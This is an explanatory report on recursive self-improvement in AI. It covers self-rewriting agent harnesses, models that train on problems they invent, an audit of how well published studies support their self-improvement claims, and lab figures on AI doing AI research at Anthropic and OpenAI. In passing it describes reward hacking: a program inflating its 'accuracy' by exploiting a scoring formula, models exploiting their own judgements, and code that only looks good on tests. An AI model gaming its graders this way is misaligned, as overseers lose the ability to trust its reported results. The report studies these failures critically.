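The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step in which the language model o1 decides what to improve. People wrote that step's instructions for coding, where an agent that gets better at its tasks plausibly also gets better at rewriting its own code. An agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't get better at rewriting its code.

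*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the improver and the part that does the task into one program that can edit all of its own code. The improver starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of that code. As before, an archive keeps the results.

The system worked on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward formulas for training a simulated four-legged robot. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%, but it started at zero because the initial program didn't give its answers in the required format, so they were all marked wrong. Random guesses in the correct format would have been right about half the time. A reviewer program designed by people scored 63%.

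The robot job is a better test of whether the skill is general. The program wrote rewards for walking forwards during the search, but in the final test it had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. It nearly always wrote a reward that made the robot jump, while a hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote one that made it stand tall. However, the program's median score was only slightly higher, at 0.372 against 0.348, and the difference could be chance.

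### Does a better improver carry over?

Zhang and colleagues then gave experienced improvers an unfamiliar job, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver so that it couldn't change any further, let it produce new marking programs for 50 rounds, and measured

gain = accuracy of the best new program − accuracy of the starting program

They also separated the experienced improver from the experienced task program. These are the median results of five runs:

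| Improver | Starting task program | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 |
| Original | Experienced | 10 |
| Experienced | Original | 62 |
| Experienced | Experienced | 63 |

This comes close to the comparison needed to test for recursive self-improvement. The original and experienced improvers started with the same task program and had the same number of rounds, and the experienced one did far better. Its advantage carried over to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues think the advantage came from general habits the program had added to itself, such as recording scores and keeping notes. In one note, the program wrote that its latest version had overcorrected, since it was accepting 94% of papers and had become less accurate.

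The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the marking programs also started at zero for giving answers in the wrong format. There are only four possible marks, so random guesses in the right format would be correct about a quarter of the time. Much of the 62-point gain could therefore come from learning to use the right format.

The advantage also shrank in a longer test. When the improvers could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced programs reached 64% marking accuracy and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be chance. If accuracy can't go much above 64%, that limit could be hiding a real difference. The test therefore doesn't rule out accelerating improvement, though Zhang and colleagues say they haven't established it.

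### Practising on problems the model invents

Rewriting the harness leaves the model as it was. To change the weights, a system needs something to learn from, and *Absolute Zero* (2025) has the model invent its own programming problems. For example, it might write a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item, and choose the list 1, 2, 3 as input. A computer runs the program and gets 2, 1. That makes three kinds of problem possible:

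- given the program and the input 1, 2, 3, predict the output
- given the program and the output 2, 1, find an input that produces it
- given several inputs and their outputs, write the program

The computer rejects programs that don't run, aren't safe, or give different results each time. It can also check the model's solutions by running code. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the results. No person has to write the problems or mark the answers.

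The "Zero Data" in the paper's subtitle means that people add no problems after pretraining. The first requirement in the paper's algorithm is still a "Pretrained base LLM" (large language model). An untrained network would run into the bootstrapping problem, because it would produce random characters, which would almost never form a working program, and so it would have nothing to practise on. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of chess give even a random player a list of legal moves.

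### When nothing reliable checks the answers

If a model answered 60% of a set of questions correctly and then trained on all its answers, 40% of its training examples would be wrong. A checker that removed the wrong answers would leave only correct examples. If the model graded its own answers instead, it would tend to keep the wrong ones it rated most likely to be correct.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found much the same pattern. Training a model on its own output works when the answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and works less well when they can't. The survey lists three typical failures: a model confirms its own errors, its output deteriorates over successive rounds of training, or its answers become too alike. Models that reward themselves also learn to exploit their own judgements.

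Asking a model to think again doesn't reliably fix its mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation, revision improved style and fluency more consistently than faithfulness to the original. Most newer systems therefore use an outside check, such as running code or looking something up.

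Even an automatic checker can be wrong. In one experiment by Zelikman and colleagues, a program scored over 1,000% "accuracy" because it returned its predictions in a form that the scoring formula miscounted. Training on such results would have rewarded the error.

### Choosing what to improve

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, let a model change both its harness and its weights. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and a minimal harness. Each experiment allowed ten rounds of up to three hours each. The system could write code, make training examples, retrain itself and run its own tests. Once a new version worked well enough to run, it took over the job of making further improvements.

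In the most open experiment, the researchers told the system to improve its abilities but didn't say which ones or how they would measure them. In three others they named a broad goal. They tested the final systems on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks on the command line):

| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | SimpleQA | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
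|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 82.0% | 12.4% |
| None named | 73.2% | 56.7% | 77.2% | 9.0% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| Tool use | 70.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 14.6% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 5.6% |

The system was given no goal, yet it improved at science and mathematics without any feedback from those tests. This is progress towards a machine that chooses its own direction. The mathematics gain is tiny, though. The score on AIME rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is only three more correct answers out of 90, since the system tried each of the 30 problems three times. The science gain is about 48 more correct answers out of 594, which is harder to attribute to chance. Both gains came from a single change to the harness during a run of almost 29 hours, and the model's weights did not change.

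The knowledge experiment did change the weights. A new harness first raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. So an improved system can make further improvements. But Qu and colleagues did not have the original system attempt the second step from the same point, so the experiment doesn't show whether the updated system was also better at making improvements.

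Keeping old abilities proved harder than adding new ones. The same knowledge system lost 12 points on science questions and more than half its score on Terminal-Bench. Qu and colleagues also ran these four experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as outside improvers, for 12 final systems in all. Every one scored lower than the starting system on at least one of the four tests, although the instructions were to preserve other abilities. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, since one task on Terminal-Bench is worth about a point.

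One likely cause is that a new version only had to run to replace the old one, and the improver had no access to the results of the four tests. In a separate experiment, though, the system could request its SimpleQA scores as it worked and still finished at 65.6%, far below where it started.

The outside improvers are much stronger models, but they didn't consistently do better than the small model working on itself. This doesn't show that a model is especially good at improving itself, because the outside improvers stopped early. Of the 30 hours available, Sol used little more than one and Astra between four and seven, while the small model used at least 24.

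### What people still supplied

| System | What it could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | The improver's code | Model, practice problems, scoring |
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | The coding agent's code | Models, diagnosis step, tasks, scoring, archive rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | The code for both the task and the improver | Model, tasks, scoring, archive rules |
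| *Absolute Zero* | Weights and practice problems | Pretrained starting model, three kinds of problem, checking by running code |
| Qu and colleagues | Harness, weights, training examples and local tests | Pretrained starting model, training tools, rule for accepting versions, final tests |

These systems can change far more of themselves than the robot that learned to recharge could, including the program that makes the changes. But all five start with a pretrained model, and the results suggest that the model matters more than anything else people supplied. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the improver usually made no progress, although the procedure was the same. If the gains came mainly from the procedure, the improver should have progressed with the weaker model too, only more slowly.

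### Is pretraining an inheritance or a design?

Pretraining can be seen as a kind of culture. A child who grew up without language or teaching wouldn't work out algebra alone, yet nobody says that teachers and books designed the adult's mind. Most people whose writing is used to train language models wrote it for other reasons, such as to tell a story, argue about football or explain how to fix a tap. Turing also distinguished the program for a child's mind from the education it would receive. On this view, a model that learns from human writing and then improves itself has developed in much the same way as a person.

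The opposing view is that a pretrained model still depends on human design, because it begins with human writing and so starts with much of what the claim was supposed to explain. That writing includes instructions for building better programs. When Zelikman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to improve a program that improves other programs, it suggested genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to escape a dead end. The model didn't have to discover either method, because engineers had already worked them out and described them in textbooks.

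But in the same example, GPT-4 also proposed ways of organising its own work that resemble methods researchers published after its training data ended. It had combined familiar ideas in a way that wasn't in its training data, as people often do when they invent things.

The comparison with culture seems fair as a reply to the objection that people wrote the machine's abilities by hand, since the model learned to understand bug reports without anyone writing rules for it. But the comparison does little to show that a machine could reach human-level intelligence without people. A child and a language model both inherit a culture, but evolution produced the child's brain, while engineers chose the model's learning rule. Without human writing, none of these five systems would have a working improver.

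Culture also grows, because people add to what they inherit and the next generation learns from the additions. A language model would do something similar if its own work taught its successors things that human writing couldn't. The 48 examples in the knowledge experiment are a very small step in that direction, and the system that learned from them ended up worse at science.

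## How well published studies support claims of self-improvement

The self-rewriting programs raised their scores, but few of the experiments tested whether a later improver was better than an earlier one. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* counts how often the wider literature includes such tests. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or summary, and found 173. More than half had appeared since the start of September.

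They then excluded surveys, proposals and pure theory. That left 114 studies in which a system went through rounds of changes and kept some of them, and the researchers reported the results. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving.

All 114 studies claim that the final system is better than the initial one. Some also claim that gains build up from round to round, or that the improver itself has got better. A higher final score supports only the first claim, so Chen and colleagues looked in the studies for the test that each claim needs.

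### What the 90 studies report

| Claim | Test that would support it | Studies that report the test |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up over rounds | Separate checks at several rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim it (60%) |
| The procedure would work again | Separate checks on two or more full reruns | 20 of 90 (22%) |
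| The loop beats other uses of the same resources | A rival method with an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| The improver got better | A same-start comparison with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim it (15%) |

Of the 36 studies without a fully held-out test, 14 used their test tasks to make choices, such as which version to report. Another five kept only some test tasks separate from their development tasks, eight don't explain how they separated the two, and nine tested only on their development tasks.

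Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some comparison, and the new process came out ahead in 22 of those. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with a run in which it stayed frozen, but nine used a less direct test, such as freezing a different part of the system. Three compared runs from the same starting point without stating that the budgets were equal.

MetaRSI is one of the four studies that met the full standard. According to Chen and colleagues, its researchers made two copies of the same released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated improver. With equal budgets, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. STOP, the early program that rewrote its own improver, also met the standard, though its results depended on the language model.

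Cost explains part of the pattern, because full reruns are expensive when each one trains a model or runs thousands of agent attempts. Of the 90 studies, 66 ran their loop once or don't report how many times they ran it. Chen and colleagues don't count a missing test as a failed one, and they stress that their results don't show that current systems fail to improve. The other 22 improvers may well have got better, but the reported comparisons can't establish it.

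### How far to trust the count

An AI assistant did much of the coding by reading each paper and proposing an answer to every item on a long checklist, citing the relevant passage. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from the assistant, sided with the person 174 times and with the assistant three times. By that standard, about 19% of the assistant's first-pass answers in the sample were wrong.

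Chen and colleagues corrected the sample, tightened the rules and recoded the other studies, again with AI help. A separate coder checked every study that claimed a better improver or seemed to test for one, so the figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable than the other figures. But for 85 of the 114 studies, nobody checked the other answers individually.

The errors seem to have made the figures in the full count too high. The corrected sample includes 22 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving. Of these, 45% used tasks that played no part in selection and 14% checked two or more reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the full count. This evidence is only suggestive because the sample is small (45% is ten studies).

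The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase, so Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known studies from another survey, 18 of which their search hadn't found. The results were similar. Of the eight studies that claimed a better improver, only STOP passed the strict test. Chen and colleagues ruled out *Hyperagents* because its transfer experiment moved the experienced task program along with the improver. But Zhang and colleagues also compared both improvers on the original task program, so a reader could reasonably count *Hyperagents* as passing.

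### Progress that is only luck

A system can appear to improve even if none of its changes help. Suppose an agent tries 99 rewrites, all exactly as good as the original, and keeps a rewrite whenever its test score beats the best so far. The scores differ only by luck. The first rewrite has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original. The second has to beat both, so its chance is 1 in 3, and the last has to beat 99 others. On average, the number of rewrites the agent keeps is

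1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

An observer would see about four improvements in a row. If the luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points, above the first. That gain would come entirely from luck, and the average gain on fresh tasks would be zero.

Chen and colleagues prove this for scores whose errors are independent. In real systems, candidates often face the same tasks, so their errors tend to be correlated and luck may produce fewer false improvements. Researchers can measure the effect of luck directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or random acceptance, but only 17 of the 90 studies report a control of this general kind.

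### A judge that makes the same mistakes

Fresh tasks don't help if the grader is easy to fool. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small language model on its own verdicts. The model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and then learned to prefer the kind of answer it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

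Other judges missed many of the same errors. A panel of three models from different families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the final round of training and 65% after it. But the original judge accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two.

Zhou made this failure unusually likely by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. When models could reason, they started with 76% to 88% of their answers correct, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points instead of 74. A judge can't wrongly accept many answers if few are wrong. The danger is therefore greatest on problems a system mostly can't solve yet, which are also the ones it would need to learn from to keep improving.

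Chen and colleagues give a simple formula for how much a shared bias inflates a final test:

overstatement = share of the bias that the final grader has × growth in the bias

For example, suppose training inflates the judge's scores by 20 points. If the final grader has half that bias, the final test overstates the gain by 10 points.

### A better improver or an easier start?

Even with fresh tasks and a perfect grader, a curve that rises faster and faster doesn't show that the improver got better, because the system it works on has changed too. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver at all would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B:

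| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | **0.1** | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | **0.8** |

Suppose a run reaches A first and B later. Its record contains only the two gains in bold, so the later improver looks eight times as good as the earlier one, although the two improvers are identical. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a system close to a perfect score has little left to gain, so an improver could be getting better while its gains shrink.

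Repeating the run wouldn't help if the earlier improver always started with system A and the later one always started with system B. Researchers have to test the other pairings, most directly by giving both improvers the same starting system and the same budget. Matching the starting scores isn't enough, since A and B had the same score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's test froze the improver for a whole run and compared the result with a run in which the improver could change. This shows whether letting the improver change was useful overall, but it doesn't compare two improvers at the same point, because the two runs soon reach different systems.

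### AIDE²: a same-start comparison in practice

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops from the company Weco AI. Its final product and its improver were both checked.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model that the program trains. It writes new versions of the program until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then hands in one of them. In the outer loop, the program to improve is the research agent itself:

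1. An outer agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works on tasks in machine learning, competitive programming and harness design.
3. The system grades its solutions on data that the agent never saw.
4. The rewrite replaces the best agent so far if its average grade is higher.

People supplied the starting agent, the tasks, the budgets and the rule for keeping changes. Weco AI had developed the outer agent over two years and already used it in its products. The language models, Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop, never changed, so all the improvement was in the harness.

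In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-built agent's 0.749. Keeping seven is weak evidence that the rewrites helped, because if all 99 had been useless, the system would still have kept seven or more about one time in nine. In two further runs it kept only two and four.

The evidence from outside benchmarks, which played no part in the selection, is much stronger. The table gives each average with its standard error, and higher is better:

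| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning contests | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Machine-learning research | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

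The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and luck in selection can't explain that. None of the selection tasks involved weather forecasting, yet both rewritten agents found much the same good solution in all three forecasting runs. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found it at most once. However, the final agent clearly beat the human-built agent only on the programming contests, and the two were level on the research benchmark. Progress had also slowed, since the agent from step 85 was clearly better than the one from step 47 on only one benchmark.

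The useful rewrites dealt with ordinary engineering problems. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far, so it could get stuck refining one idea. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and every five steps it continues from the best solution with a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history, which makes its prompts up to 50 times shorter and leaves more money for other attempts. Another rewrite added a rule against picking high scores that were due to luck, but Srikanth and colleagues found that it had never changed a choice.

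A grading script failed on every test case if a single case failed, and one of the changes in the final agent is a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. Still, such a repair could raise an agent's grade without making it a better researcher, which is another reason to give the outside benchmarks more weight.

The agents also became less likely to produce code that only looked good on the test. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then used the results in real training runs. The starting agent's code crashed in those runs or kept less than half of its apparent speed-up in 21 of 38 cases, compared with 12 for the final agent and 15 for the human-built one. Nobody had selected for this improvement. The three-case difference between the final agent and the human-built one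 could easily be chance.

### The result of the comparison

Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether a discovered agent was also better at improving agents. Two outer agents tried to improve the agent from step 47. One was the human-built agent that had driven the original run, and the other was the step-47 agent itself. Each made three separate runs of 50 steps from the same starting point.

The runs driven by the discovered agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those driven by the human-built agent at 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, so the discovered agent may have been the more efficient improver. But the runs varied too much for three with each agent to establish this, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say a decisive test would need more runs, with every final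 agent tested on the outside benchmarks, and would cost too much.

The tie still shows that an agent found by a search in a few days was not obviously worse at the outer job than one people had developed over two years. But improvements can speed up further improvement only if the discovered agent is better at that job, and the experiment gives no sign of a large advantage. It also leaves out the agent that the run started from. Comparing that agent with the one from step 47 would show more directly whether the rewrites had produced a better improver.

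AIDE² isn't one of the four studies in the count of 26, because Srikanth and colleagues don't claim that their improver got better.

### Gains outside the tasks that guided the search

Chen and colleagues found that 24 of the 114 studies reported gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate check. Most of the others don't report scores on both the original measure and a separate check for the same system, so readers can't tell whether they have the same problem.

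In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite an agent's harness using feedback from legal tasks, then tested the result on three other benchmarks of professional work. With no restrictions on the rewriting, the score on the legal tasks rose from 89.4 to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks rose only from 39.7 to 40.3. The new harness also used more than twice as much text per attempt. They tested four earlier methods in the same way, and two of them lowered the agent's average on the other benchmarks.

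Their own method restrains the rewriting. It limits how many changes each proposal can contain, rejects changes that mention particular tasks, and requires a bigger gain from changes that cost more to run. The score on the legal tasks rose by only 1.1 points, but the outside average reached 43.6. This method had the smallest gain in training and the largest elsewhere, so a steep training curve can be a bad guide to which method works best. However, people designed the rules that restrained the rewriting.

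In other studies, the gains shrank over time. ECG-RSI improves a model that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Chen and colleagues report that the model's error rate on the examples that supplied feedback fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores on three of the benchmarks fell. The system did improve, but about four-fifths of the outside gain came in the first round.

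A-Evolve-Training, which automates the later stages of a language model's training, used a public leaderboard as part of its feedback. Its development score reached record highs, but the external result its researchers cared about did not improve. The researchers don't present the work as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, kept a useful part of its gain when tested on new problems. Its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 programming exercises that guided its search. Its researchers then froze the agent and tested it on two held-out sets of real software problems, where it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, about 24% and 31% of the original rise. An agent produced by a rival method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, lost 3.4 points on the first of those sets. The Mendel agent therefore seems to have learned some general habits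 for working with code, along with much that helped only on the exercises it had practised.

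## What AI laboratories' records show about machines building machines

The systems in those studies mostly changed the code around a fixed model. AI companies build new models, and since 2025 they have given more and more of that work to their existing models.

### How companies made the strongest models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through the same stages as earlier language models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). People choose the reinforcement learning tasks, such as fixing a bug, and decide what counts as success.

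A training run also takes a great deal of engineering, and AI now does much of it. The work includes writing the software that spreads the computation over 100,000 chips, starting the run, watching for crashes and testing the result.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI is "grown, more than designed", as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported. That is right about Astra's skills, since nobody wrote down the steps it uses to prove a theorem. But people still choose a model's starting design, the conditions it is trained under and which versions to build on.

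Models made this way can write and repair software, operate a computer, find unknown security holes and solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, these problems include the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about ninety years. An internal OpenAI model solved it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a program into unfamiliar games without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra needed a special setup to get this score, one that let it keep its reasoning from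 one move to the next. On the standard test, which wipes the reasoning after every move, it scored 62.7%. Astra is less dependable at ordinary office work. It scored 59.3% on one set of realistic tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating longer workflows.

### Who writes the code

Before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure covers lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include some that other software generated.

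The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined what the figure implies about research. He assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as before, and every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

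The whole process speeds up by less than its fastest part. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work eight times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only five, because people would still take as long as before to do the rest. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

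One of Anthropic's tests comes close to comparing models from the same starting point. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

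The later model is clearly better at making this kind of improvement, although Anthropic doesn't give the two models' budgets. The test can't show why, because people and AI both worked on the models released between those dates, and a rise from 3 to 52 would look the same if people had done all the work.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

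"Leading" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

- **Level 3:** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **Level 4:** AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **Level 5:** AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with nobody involved.

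More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. So the 26% covers work in which a person still gave the instruction and watched over the result.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The figure therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be explained by bias, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

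### An outside look at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training, and interviewed about 15 staff members.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On an index that combines many benchmarks, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was less precise, and it would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

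METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

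Anthropic's staff thought AI helped them far more than that. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the polls very little weight. People had answered them without much thought, and making each person type, test and debug 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

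The 1.9 could be misleading. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve most, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI having done any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. That acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

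Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in full because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from the published version, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given away commercial secrets and shown other companies how to go faster.

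The timing is also somewhat suspicious, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors like fast progress. But the company's chief executive was calling for slower development at the time. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though it uses computing that AI companies provide.

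### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that between March and October of that year, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

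The rates vary a lot with the kind of work. Some of those below come from the company's own summary, and the others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
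| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the software that serves models to users | 25% |

The 29% figure is the most relevant to whether intelligence could arise without being designed. A system that developed without direction would have to make its own practice tasks and tests, and that work ranks near the bottom of the list.

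OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period since late 2024. Because the two periods overlap, the 17% understates any recent speed-up, so it can be compared only roughly with Anthropic's figure of 1.9.

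People still came up with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. When the company asked its researchers where these ideas had come from, they credited a person with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them had the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

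OpenAI's earlier report of September 2026, also called *Research acceleration*, describes its agents as an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and intends it to work under human supervision too.

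### Can they do original research?

Deciding what to try takes more judgement than finishing an assigned task. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make such decisions, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model was given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's proposal higher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

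Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, which made winning easier. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is still informative because they were all tested on the same moments.

Anthropic has also had AI run a research project from start to finish. It gave a team of Claude agents the AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

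The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The score let the agents try one idea after another and see which helped. Much research has no such score, and there the agents still depend on people. According to Infobae, some of OpenAI's researchers said that agents lack taste in research, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and produce low-quality work that needs close checking before anyone scales it up. METR came to a related conclusion about Anthropic, which McCandlish summarised as saying that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

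### How near is full automation?

Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be very near. He writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts it less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

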